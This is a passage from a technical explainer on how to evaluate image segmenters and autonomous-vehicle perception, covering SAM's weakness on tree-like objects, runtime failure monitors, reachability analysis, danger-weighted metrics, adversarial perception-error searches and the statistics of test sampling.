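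Grouping objects in fives would raise a correlation of 0.4 to 0.70, and groups of 20 would raise it to 0.89. The inflation should be smaller here because the objects in a group also had similar IoU, but that means they were grouped partly by the outcome CPR is supposed to predict. MOSE, with the largest groups, had the strongest correlation, at −0.94. The trend is probably real, since the synthetic experiment found it without grouping. But the grouped figures don't measure how well CPR predicts SAM's error on a single object, such as one particular fence, which a tester needs to know when choosing individual test objects.

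### Is the limitation fundamental?

The Duke researchers also tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning SAM on up to 1,024 images from DIS5K, chosen at random, by low IoU, or by high tree-likeness. Average IoU improved, but it still fell as tree-likeness rose, even on the images used for fine-tuning. Choosing the most tree-like images worked slightly worse than choosing at random. The researchers conclude that the weakness is a "fundamental limitation".

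The experiment is too narrow for that conclusion. The researchers trained only the mask decoder, the small network that turns features into a mask, and left the image encoder unchanged. If the encoder's features no longer record where the twigs are within a patch, training the decoder can't recover their positions, but training the encoder might. HQ-SAM doesn't answer the question either, because its developers also kept SAM's encoder and decoder frozen. The researchers write that the encoder "certainly plays a central role" and leave finding the responsible component to later work.

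Training can reduce a failure without removing the correlation between tree-likeness and IoU. Suppose SAM's IoU rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on a kettle and from 0.30 to 0.70 on a wire basket. The kettle still scores higher, so the rank correlation is unchanged, but most of the problem is gone. For a safety evaluator, the IoU on tree-like objects matters more than the ranking.

The comparison with specialised models is also evidence against the word "fundamental". The researchers evaluated IS-Net and iShapeInst, which their developers had trained on DIS5K and iShape respectively. They also trained a Mask R-CNN on the deer images, starting from weights pretrained on COCO. The table gives rank correlations with IoU for these models and for the SAM family average.

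| Test set | CPR, SAM family | CPR, specialised model | Separability, SAM family | Separability, specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIS5K | −0.69 | −0.61 | Not reported | Not reported |
| iShape branches | −0.84 | −0.78 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| iShape fences | −0.86 | −0.61 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| iShape antennas | −0.30 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| iShape wires | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
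| Plittersdorf deer | Not reported | Not reported | 0.32 | −0.07 |

The specialised models clearly share less of SAM's weakness related to separability. For CPR, their correlations on DIS5K and on branches are nearly as strong as SAM's. The claim that they don't share the CPR weakness rests on their higher overall IoU, which also fell much less steeply as CPR rose. Those results are better described as a smaller weakness than as no weakness.

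So a network can learn to outline tree-like objects if its training data contain enough of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM's training images contained few. The failure could then come from a gap in the data, which SAM's developers could fill, rather than a limit of the design. Testing this would require training SAM's encoder on many tree-like objects and measuring IoU at high CPR again.

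### The same weakness in newer segmenters

SAM 3 has a new image encoder and new training data, so it may not have inherited SAM's weaknesses. Testing this directly would require measuring CPR and IoU for SAM 3's masks on the same objects, but the published evidence is less direct.

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), Meta's paper on the model, compares SAM 3 with SAM 2.1 on 37 datasets, using mouse clicks as prompts. Mean IoU was 66.1 for SAM 3 and 66.4 for SAM 2.1 after one click, and 85.1 and 84.3 after five. With click prompts, the new model outlines objects about as well as the old one on average. Its performance on branches could still have changed a lot without much effect on an average over 37 datasets.

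Several papers report trouble with fine detail. *SAM3-UNet* (2025) states that SAM 3 often gives only coarse boundaries for fine-grained structures, but gives this as a reason for its own method, not as a measured result. *From Boundaries to Semantics* (2026), which studies microscope images of rock, cites earlier work in which masks from SAM leaked across or smoothed over the faint borders between mineral grains. These errors match the low-separability failure, but they come from SAM, an older model than SAM 3.

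*MedSAM3* (2025) reports that SAM 3 "almost completely fails" on two medical datasets, RAVIR and DSB 2018. The weakness on tree-like shapes could explain the failure on RAVIR, which shows retinal blood vessels, but not the one on DSB 2018, which shows compact cell nuclei. The paper suggests that SAM 3 may handle medical terms poorly, which would explain both failures and might also explain its trouble with the names of surgical instruments.

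Carion and colleagues also report that SAM 3 struggles to recognise unfamiliar fine-grained concepts and struggles with specialised domains such as thermal imagery. SAM 3 has to find every object that matches a phrase, so it can fail either by misjudging whether the concept is in the image or by drawing a bad mask. Evaluators can separate these two failures by replacing one part of the model's output and leaving the rest unchanged.

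Carion and colleagues traced part of SAM 3's shortfall to its "presence score", the model's estimate of whether the concept appears in the image. Their main metric multiplies the accuracy of this yes-or-no answer by the accuracy of the objects found. SAM 3 scored 54.0 out of 100, and human annotators scored 72.8. When the researchers replaced the presence score with one from a separate AI verifier, the overall result rose to 61.2. Using another verifier to remove bad masks added only 1.1 points, but correcting the masks' outlines might add more.

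*TAG* (2026) takes the same approach further by leaving SAM 3 unchanged and using the ground truth to correct its region shapes, its choice of category, or its decision about which concepts are present. It concludes that SAM 3 usually outlines the object well and then misnames or suppresses it. In one example, the confidence for the correct concept, a vehicle, fell below the threshold, so the whole vehicle was labelled as background. An evaluator who saw only the final mask might have blamed the outline. The finding doesn't transfer to fences and vessels, though, because correcting an object's name can't show whether SAM 3 would fill in the gaps between a fence's wires.

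A recent alternative makes the outline itself readable. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model that accepts images to draw a box around each object and then list a few control points. Ordinary code turns the points into a closed curve and fills it to make the mask. The curve can't leave its box, so if a cyclist's arm is missing from the mask, anyone can check whether the box cut it off or the curve went wrong inside the box.

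LLMSeg's weakness is in drawing the curves that outline an object. On a sample of COCO images, its boxes scored almost as well as SAM 3's (an average precision of 66.6 against 68.0), but its masks scored much lower (50.5 against 59.2). Hamdi lists imprecise boundaries and shapeless classes among LLMSeg's limitations. Readable points also show only where an error is, not why the language model put a point in the wrong place. A fence would be a good test, because in the main configuration the first outline has no holes and the model has to cut them out in later corrections.

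### Heat maps

People often explain a network's answer with a heat map, which colours the pixels that most influenced the answer. A common method computes, for each pixel, how much the network's score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If the shuttle's segmenter misses a woman beside a hedge and the heat map highlights the hedge, people would naturally conclude that the hedge confused the segmenter.

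Such maps can change completely when the image barely changes. Suppose part of a network passes on the larger of two inputs, as parts of many networks do. With inputs of 0.51 and 0.50, the score depends only on the first, so the map marks only that one. If the second input rises by 0.02, the map marks only the second, although the score rises by just 0.01. Real networks contain huge numbers of parts like this. If adding a little noise to the image produces a different map, the first map was a poor basis for a conclusion.

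A heat map can also be stable but reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones and drew the maps again. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, so they mostly reflected edges in the image rather than what the network had learned.

LIME, another technique, hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the network's answer. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, object that such models only approximate the network and explain one prediction at a time. Someone must first choose which images to explain, and this doesn't scale to thousands of errors.

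The Duke researchers used a related kind of map more carefully. They computed which patches SAM's encoder attends to and summarised each map with Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring patches have similar values and low when the map is fragmented. On DIS5K, Moran's I had a rank correlation of −0.89 with CPR for the larger SAM model. Attention therefore tended to be more fragmented for objects with dense branches, which the researchers take as support for their explanation.

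That evidence is weaker than the number makes it look. The researchers used the true mask to guide how they computed the maps. If attention simply followed the object, it would look fragmented on a tree and compact on a ball, even in a model that segmented both perfectly. They could check this by computing the same maps for tree-like objects that SAM segments well.

### Generated and edited images

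A heat map is made after the network has produced its output, without changing the image. An evaluator can learn more by changing the image and checking how the output changes. Image generators have made this much easier. In 2023 Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues at Bosch described PromptAttack, which combines attributes such as an object's colour, its surroundings and the weather into descriptions of rare subgroups. It uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from each description and runs the classifier on them. Like the SliceLine search, it covers only combinations of a few attributes.

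An image generator can supply pictures that may not exist in any test set, such as a pram on a snowy crossing at night, and the evaluator knows what each picture is supposed to show. But the generator may leave out the pram or draw it incorrectly, and the detector is then blamed for the generator's mistake, so a person has to check the pictures behind each finding. The generator also draws the street, the light and the pram anew each time, so a higher miss rate for "pram at night" than for "pram by day" may come from something other than the darkness that changed in the pictures.

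Editing a real photograph keeps more of the scene fixed. In the umbrella example, the evaluator can use a program to remove the umbrella from each photograph and fill in what it hid, then run the segmenter again. If the segmenter now finds the person, the umbrella is a plausible cause. But the edit may leave traces that affect the result, so the evaluator also needs a control edit, such as removing a bollard of similar size elsewhere in the picture. If the segmenter also finds the person after that edit, the umbrella probably wasn't the cause.

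Simulators offer the tightest control, as in the test that moved one pedestrian around a street, but their pictures differ most from camera images.

### Rules that a person can read

A driving company may not need to know why its detector fails if it can state the conditions under which it fails. Salvi and colleagues tried to learn those conditions from data. They ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on street images from BDD100K and recorded whether it missed an object in each image. They also recorded eight conditions for each image: weather, type of road, time of day, whether it was blurry, whether it was low in contrast, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast.

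A program then sorted 6,127 training images into groups with similar conditions. Each group has a typical example, called a prototype. An image belongs to a group to a degree, which is what makes the method "fuzzy":

membership = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is the distance between the image's conditions and the prototype's, and σ is the spread of the group. An image identical to the prototype has membership 1, and one at distance σ has membership 0.5. Each group comes with a rule that predicts from the conditions whether the detector will miss something.

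The program found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. One covered clear nights on city streets where the image was very dark and low-contrast, and the other covered overcast days on city streets. Salvi and colleagues listed both as excluded conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), using the format of ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs. A safety engineer, a regulator or a bus driver can read these exclusions and disagree with them, which nobody can do with a network's parameters.

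The rules are readable, but they aren't very good. The ODD excludes a night with a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12, which are the prototype's values. Hardly any image will match them exactly, so whoever builds the system still has to decide how close an image must be to be excluded. The rule about overcast days also doesn't indicate why the detector has difficulty with them, and a bus company could hardly stop its service on every overcast day.

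Salvi and colleagues also used the rules as a monitor that raises an alarm while the car drives. They compared it with four other monitors, one of which raised alarms at random, on new images from within the ODD. The table gives percentages of all images, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

| Monitor | Misses caught | Misses not caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
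| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 46% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 | 47% |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 48% |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 | 40% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 | 55% |

The paper's abstract claims that the fuzzy rules increase safety more than other monitors do, but they caught the fewest misses of the five monitors. They also raised very few false alarms, so they hardly interrupted the journey. Their alarms were right slightly more often than chance. In a further test that counted only misses leading to a collision with a stopped car, they caught none.

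The first two columns of the table should add up to the same total in every row, because the detector and the images are the same, but the totals range from 40% to 47%. Whichever total is right, the detector missed something in at least four out of ten images under conditions that the rules had accepted. Salvi and colleagues say the monitor caught few of these misses because the ODD had already removed the worst conditions. That can't be the whole explanation when so many misses remain. More likely, the eight recorded conditions include little of what makes YOLOv5 miss an object. They describe the whole image, but Smajić found that the factors that mattered most for pedestrians describe the individual person.

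### What allows someone else to check the cause

An evaluator who names a cause should record enough for a colleague to disprove it, including the images, the true masks, the model's outputs, and the exact model version, prompt and confidence threshold. These details can determine the result. The Duke figures, for example, are for a tight box prompt and the best of several masks, so a colleague who gave SAM a single click would be testing something else.

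The suspected cause also has to be a property that two people would measure the same way. CPR qualifies because anyone with the mask and the chosen width gets the same number, whereas two people could disagree about what counts as a "confusing background". A measurable property may still not be the cause, and the only way to find out is to change it and see whether the errors change. The Duke texture experiment did this, but nobody tested the fuzzy rules by brightening the dark images to see whether YOLOv5 would then find the missing objects.

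For the shuttle, suppose an evaluator suspects that low sun makes pedestrians hard to separate from the glare behind them. She selects 400 low-sun images with one pedestrian in each, and the segmenter misses 120 of the pedestrians. She measures how separable each person is from the background and confirms that separability is lower for the missed ones. Then she darkens the glare behind every person and reruns the segmenter, which misses 50. As a control, she instead darkens an equal area elsewhere in each image, and the segmenter misses 117. Finally, she adds glare behind 400 people filmed at noon, and the misses rise from 20 to 95.

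Low separability then explains most but not all of the failure, since the model still misses 50 people. She can look for what those 50 have in common. If the first edit had changed nothing, she could have dropped glare as a possible cause and tested the next one on the same 400 images.

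## When does a perception error become a hazard?

The evaluator in the low-sun example knows that glare makes the shuttle's segmenter miss people, but she doesn't yet know which misses would have put anyone in danger. Of the 120 people it missed, some were probably on the far pavement, the segmenter would have found others a moment later, and a few may have been directly in front of the bus. To tell them apart, she has to look at the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame, the planner, which chooses a path and a speed, and the brakes.

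### An aircraft that leaves the runway

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) compared perception errors with system failures in a flight simulator. They studied TaxiNet, a neural network that guides a small Cessna along a runway using a camera on the aircraft's right wing. For each image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A simple controller turns the aircraft back towards the line in proportion to the two estimates. The aircraft rolls at a constant 5 m/s and fails if it reaches the runway's edge, 10 m from the centreline.

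Reachability analysis computes every starting position and heading from which the aircraft, steered by its own controller, will leave the runway within a fixed time. Engineers call this set the backward reachable tube. Every image taken from a position and heading in the tube counts as a failure image, even if the network's estimate was accurate.

Simulating a full run from each of a million starting states would have taken about 70 days. Instead, the researchers rendered one image per state and recorded how the controller would steer there. They then trained a second network to estimate how close to the edge the aircraft would come in the next 10 seconds. The whole process took about 15 hours.

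A simpler method labels an image as a failure when the network's estimate is wrong by more than a threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues found that from some starting states the network made large errors but the aircraft stayed on the runway, while from others the aircraft ran off even though the errors were too small to be flagged. Changing the threshold did not fix the mismatch. Their evidence is a map of starting states for one simulated environment, which shows that large perception errors and runway departures don't always occur together, but not how often they differ.

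The danger of a perception error depends partly on the aircraft's position and heading. If the network always places the aircraft 3 m too far to the left, the controller steers right until the estimate reads zero, and the aircraft settles 3 m to the right of the centerline, still 7 m from the runway edge. An aircraft that is already 8 m from the centerline and pointing at the edge has only 2 m left, so a small error that delays its turn can take it off the runway.

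The analysis also found failures that a list of difficult conditions would have missed. From some positions, the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night. In daylight the network mistook a painted marking at the side for the centreline, but at night the marking was too dark to cause this error. From other positions, night was worse because the centreline was hard to see.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the reachability labels to warn of dangerous images during taxiing, and set its threshold to catch 99.5% of them. On two runways kept out of training, it caught 98.1% to 99.9% of dangerous images. But on one of these, San Francisco, it classified only 70% to 72% of images correctly, so it raised many false alarms. When the aircraft slowed down at each alarm, the share of starting states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. These shares aren't accident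 rates, because the starting states include many positions that a taxiing aircraft rarely reaches.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

Reachability analysis requires a simulator and a model of how the vehicle moves. An evaluator who has only images and masks can still weight dangerous errors more heavily.

Distance is the simplest criterion. Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, define three areas in front of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h, with lengths of 12.5 m (the emergency braking distance), 25 m (the normal braking distance) and 50 m (twice the normal braking distance). If the segmenter misses a pedestrian in the shortest area, braking can no longer prevent a collision, and the car has to swerve.

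The areas are somewhat too small because a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 m for every second before the brakes act. Adding one second of travel to the 25 m gives about 40 m, the distance Smajić used in his pedestrian study. Brüggemann and colleagues describe the shapes of their areas as placeholders and leave out pedestrians' movement for now, so a child running towards the road from outside the area would count as irrelevant.

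The arrangement of the wrong pixels matters too. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, propose a check with three steps:

1. Ignore errors outside a critical region, which in their test is the bottom centre of the image, 60% of its width and 70% of its height.
2. Ignore errors on the border of an object if the pixel got the label of the neighbouring object, because the true border is uncertain and the planner should keep a safety margin anyway.
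3. Slide a square window over the image and report it as unsafe if at least half of the pixels in any window are wrong.

The smallest window is 20 pixels wide, which covers about 19 cm at 50 m for the camera in the paper's example. The program must also try larger windows. Suppose only the four corner pixels of a 3 by 3 block are wrong. Every 2 by 2 window inside the block has one error in four pixels, or 25%, but the whole block has four in nine, or 44%. With a threshold of 40%, only the larger window triggers an alarm.

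Cheng and colleagues show two street images where this check rates the one with 86% of its pixels right as unsafe and the one with 84% right as safe. Two chosen images can't show how often this happens. The check can also overlook errors on the thin objects that SAM segments poorly. If the wires of a fence cover a third of its area and the ground truth marks only the wires, a segmenter could miss the whole fence without any window reaching 50% wrong pixels. Cheng and colleagues note that other window shapes are possible, such as tall ones for pedestrians, but these wouldn't help with the fence.

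Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, build the danger into IoU itself:

weighted IoU = TP / (TP + sum of the weights of all wrong pixels)

In plain IoU, every wrong pixel has a weight of 1, so the segmenter in the earlier example scored 0.90 with 9,000 pedestrian pixels right and 1,000 missed. If the missed pixels belong to someone just ahead of the car and have a weight of 3, the weighted IoU is 9,000 / 12,000 = 0.75. If they belong to someone far away and have a weight of 0.5, it is 9,000 / 9,500 = 0.95.

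The weight of a pixel combines five criteria: how many people are nearby, how uncertain the network's prediction is, how unusual the location is for the predicted class, how soon the car could reach the spot, and how serious the mix-up is. Mistaking a person for road is the most serious mix-up. The uncertainty criterion is questionable because it gives less weight to high-confidence errors, which a planner is more likely to act on.

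To test the weighted score, Breitenstein and colleagues relabeled part of a nearby person as road. The image's plain mean IoU was 60.67%, close to the dataset's average of 61.47% per image, while its weighted score was 56.03%. They take this as a sign that the weighted score reflects the danger. However, they don't give the weighted score before the change, and the gap between the two scores was larger in another, unaltered image (63.29% against 57.03%). The weighted score may help find images that deserve a closer look, but this test doesn't show that it responds to the dangerous error in particular.

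### One missed frame or a whole approach

Each of these scores covers a single image, but a collision develops over many frames. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car moves 1.4 m between frames and needs 18 frames to get from 50 m to 25 m from a pedestrian. Missing the pedestrian in one of those frames does little harm. Trackers usually keep a known object on their list for a short time without new detections, so the car may not react to the gap. Brüggemann and colleagues treat a miss outside the braking area as harmless unless the network also misses the person in later frames.

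Suppose two segmenters each miss 10% of pedestrians, counted frame by frame. One misses every pedestrian in every tenth frame, while the other finds nine pedestrians in every frame and misses the tenth from first appearance to collision. The per-frame miss rate doesn't distinguish them, so the evaluator should also count approaches in which the model didn't detect the pedestrian in time for the vehicle to stop.

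In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) estimate how delays in detecting hazards add up over thousands of hours. Their simulated car switches between fast and slow driving, between intersections and open road, and between braking for a hazard and not braking. They took the rates of these changes from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the perception system either detects it immediately or overlooks it for a while. In fast driving, the average delay is 0.8 seconds on open road and 1.6 seconds at intersections.

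With a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. Reducing the chance of overlooking a hazard to 1 in 10,000 made accidents about ten times less likely. The same rate of misses caused more accidents on open road than at intersections in fast driving, but fewer in slow driving.

The accident probabilities are less reliable than these comparisons. The recordings imply on the order of 100 braking events per hour, so the car would overlook roughly a thousand hazards in 9,100 hours. In the model, therefore, only about one in a million overlooked hazards ends in a serious accident. That ratio follows from accident rates that Popov and colleagues assumed because they think such rates may be impossible to measure accurately. They present the model partly as a way to find out which assumptions matter most.

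### Searching for the most harmful errors

An evaluator can also start from the collision and look for the smallest perception error that causes it. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) did this for two planners in the CARLA driving simulator by changing the list of detected cars directly, without rendering images.

In the first stage of the search, the program deletes one car at a time from the detections and records which deletions cause a collision. For each of these cars, it then shortens the period of missed detections until the planner barely fails. In the second stage, it randomly replaces missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, keeping a change if the collision still happens and the detection score improves. This score, from the nuScenes driving dataset, combines mean average precision with errors in properties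 such as position and orientation, and its maximum is 1.

| Scenario | Missed detections after stage one | After stage two | Mean position error | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car in lane | 172 | 148 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 | 67 | Under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a parked car | 63 | 22 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 70 | 27 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
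| Turning left across traffic | 48 | 1 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

In the left turn, the planner collided with another car after a single missed detection out of 390, because the remaining detections were slightly off at the wrong moments. Most of the error sequences scored higher than 99% of the scores of BEVFusion, a leading detector, on real recordings. The score was lowest in lane following, where the car only has to adapt its speed to the vehicles in its lane. The researchers suggest this simplicity may make harmful errors harder to find.

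Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a score that penalises long runs of missed detections. The search then found an overtaking collision with only two missed detections instead of 22, but the mean position error rose from 10 cm to 21 cm. In some cases the errors shifted a car's position step by step, which misled the tracker. Penalising one kind of error more heavily may therefore just push the search towards another kind.

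Such sequences are probably rare. Before the search, the researchers had tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. When they randomly disturbed the harmful sequences, most of the collisions soon disappeared. But 100 samples without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of samples would cause one. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can add up the probability of all harmful sequences, so the search can reveal a weakness in a planner but not how often it would cause a collision. Developers can use the examples to improve the planner.

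### From an allowed accident probability to a miss rate

Aviation engineers often start from an acceptable probability of failure and work down to requirements for each component. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches into the events that could cause it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a fault tree for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign.

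A wrong or missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs, so its allowed probability is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The fault tree divides this among the cockpit display, other hardware and the sign detector. Engineers usually leave software errors out of fault trees and control them through strict development rules. Pai includes the detector's misses because a network's error rate over many images can be treated as a probability. The detector's share is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, assuming a four-hour flight that passes two signs.

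The detector receives 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(failure) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1 the result is about 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the allowance. The allowance is used up at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, and calculates that checking it with a suitable margin takes at least 26,393 independent test images.

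A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can thus meet a target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, but the calculation assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. Pai gives a justification for this assumption, though it is hard to reconcile with the timing. At the top taxi speed of 15.4 m/s, the pilot's three-second reaction takes 46 m and braking takes another 20 m. Because the system must detect the sign within 85 m, it has about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, to do so. All 12 images therefore show the same sign in almost the same light.

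Suppose the sun is behind the sign in 2% of approaches, and the network misses the sign in 60% of images from those approaches and 9% of images from the others. The average miss rate is still 10%, so the network meets the requirement. But when the sun is behind the sign, the chance of missing at least 7 of 12 images is 67%, which makes the overall chance of failure about 1.3%, more than 60 times the allowance. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring the failure rate per approach, or by requiring a low miss rate in each known bad condition.

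The tree also covers only part of the system's behaviour. Pai assumes a working camera and no objects that resemble the sign, and derives requirements for missed signs but not for false warnings.

### When a language model reasons from the masks

Some systems pass a segmenter's masks to a vision-language model, for example by drawing numbered outlines on the image, and ask it what is happening or what to do next. Errors in the masks can make its answer wrong even if its reasoning is sound. A ragged outline around a pedestrian probably won't change the answer to "Is anyone in front of the bus?", but a missing outline might, because the pedestrian no longer has a number. If the model receives only a list of the outlined objects, it can't recover the missing person. If it also receives the original image, it may detect the person anyway, or it may rely on the outlines and miss the person.

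Small mask errors can matter more for other questions. If two people share one outline, the language model may count one person. If the outline of a hand runs into the machine beside it, the model may answer that they are touching. To measure how much the masks contribute to wrong answers, an evaluator can ask the same questions with ground-truth masks and with the segmenter's masks. If the model gets a question wrong in both cases, the fault is probably in the language model, and if it does so only with the segmenter's masks, the fault is probably in the segmenter. As with the planners, a mask whose IoU barely changed may cause the largest change in an answer.

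### How far to trust a simulated crash

The collisions Sadeghi and colleagues simulated are good evidence about the planners they tested, since the same inputs would lead the same planner to make the same choices in a real car. It is less certain that those choices would end in a crash, because the other simulated cars follow precomputed paths and don't react, whereas a human driver might brake. The researchers saw little difference when they ran the full simulation, but they had chosen scenarios with little interaction between cars.

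The TaxiNet results depend more on the simulator because the network's errors come from simulated images. The painted marking that misled the network might be more worn on the real runway, or the camera might record it differently. Developers could check this by filming the marking from a real aircraft and seeing whether the network's estimate jumps towards it. The network wouldn't need to steer, so the test would put nobody at risk.

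A simulated run without a crash is weaker evidence, especially if the simulator leaves out conditions that cause the perception errors. For example, a simulator that doesn't model low sun would miss any shuttle crashes caused by low sun on winter afternoons.

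## How does a known failure profile change the test?

Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses 20% of people in night rain and 0.1% of people in all other conditions, and night rain makes up 1% of driving. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume one pedestrian per frame. The overall miss rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

Two thirds of all misses happen in night rain, which makes up 1% of driving. But if an evaluator picks 10,000 frames at random, only about 100 show night rain, and about 20 of those contain a miss. With so few frames, the evaluator can only estimate that the miss rate in night rain is between roughly 12% and 28%. The other 9,900 frames test conditions in which the detector almost always succeeds.

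### Sampling each slice separately

An evaluator who knows about the weakness can sample night rain separately, take more of it than its share of driving, and correct for this afterwards. The correction weights each slice's miss rate by how often the slice occurs:

overall miss rate = 0.01 × (miss rate in night rain) + 0.99 × (miss rate elsewhere)

Suppose the sample has 1,130 night-rain frames with 226 misses and 8,870 other frames with 9 misses. The raw miss rate is 235 in 10,000, or 2.35%, almost eight times the true rate. The weighted rate matches the true rate of 0.3%.

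The best number of frames per slice follows from a rule called Neyman allocation. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it, each slice gets samples in proportion to its size times the spread of results within it. If a detector misses a share p of people, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), so

night rain: 0.01 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.0040

elsewhere: 0.99 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 0.0313

Night rain should therefore get 0.0040 / 0.0353, or about 11% of the frames. This lowers the variance of the estimated overall miss rate from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ with random frames to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Random sampling would need about 24,000 frames to be as precise. The estimate for night rain also becomes much more precise, with the range for its miss rate narrowing to about 18% to 22%. Taking half of all frames from night rain would be worse, with a variance of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, because a third of the misses still happen elsewhere.

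The rule needs the miss rates that the test is supposed to measure. Evaluators can estimate them from the failure profile or a small pilot test, or update the allocation as results come in, as the method in *TS-Neyman* does. A wrong guess does little harm. If the detector turned out to be no worse in night rain than elsewhere, giving night rain 11% of the frames would raise the variance by only about 11% compared with random sampling. However, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the gain is often marginal on noisy real-world data, and that slices help less when they match the model's errors badly.

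Wrong weights do more damage. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Weighted by the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about 4 to 3, the accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, if night rain is really 2% of driving, the detector's overall miss rate is 0.5% instead of 0.3%, and adding more frames won't correct the mistake.

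Wiesbrock, who works on automatic trains, proposes that engineers list what can occur in the ODD, give each item a probability, and describe dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians in rain. A program then draws test cases from this model. Engineers should keep dividing the list into finer classes until all cases within a class have about the same failure rate. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

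### How many trials a claim needs

If a detector fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed for the 1% claim rises from about 300 to 473.

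A test that allows no failures also rejects many good detectors. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, passes 300 trials only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a longer test that limits both kinds of mistake:

n ≥ (z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the allowed failure rate and p is the rate the developers expect. The value z₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a detector that fails at rate p, and z₂ on the accepted risk of passing one that fails at rate p₀. Both are 1.645 when each risk is 5%. With p₀ = 1% and p = 0.5%, the test needs about 3,130 trials, and the detector passes if it fails no more than about 22 of them.

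These numbers apply separately to each group the evaluator wants to make a claim about. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the train misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock therefore requires proof for each group. With an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 divided by the number of trials, that would take about 300 million failure-free trials per group.

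### Why video frames are not independent trials

A camera that records ten frames per second produces 300 frames in half a minute, but those frames aren't independent trials, and neither are Pai's 12 images of one sign.

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) describes the dependence between frames with two probabilities: that a detected object stays detected in the next frame, and that a missed object is found again. Suppose these are 99% and 9%. The detector then misses the object in 10% of frames, and each run of misses lasts 11 frames on average. If frames were independent, the same miss rate would produce runs of 1.1 frames on average. The chance of missing the object in any given five consecutive frames is about 7%, compared with 1 in 100,000 under independence.

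Long gaps in detection are more dangerous than short ones. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that in simulated highway driving, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision when the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

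The correlation between neighbouring frames in the example is 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90. The number of independent frames that would give the same information about the miss rate is

300 × (1 − 0.90) / (1 + 0.90) ≈ 16

Even 16 is too high, because all 300 frames show the same person on the same street in the same weather. Evaluators should count approaches or drives rather than frames, and collect the 1,130 night-rain frames on as many different nights and streets as they can.

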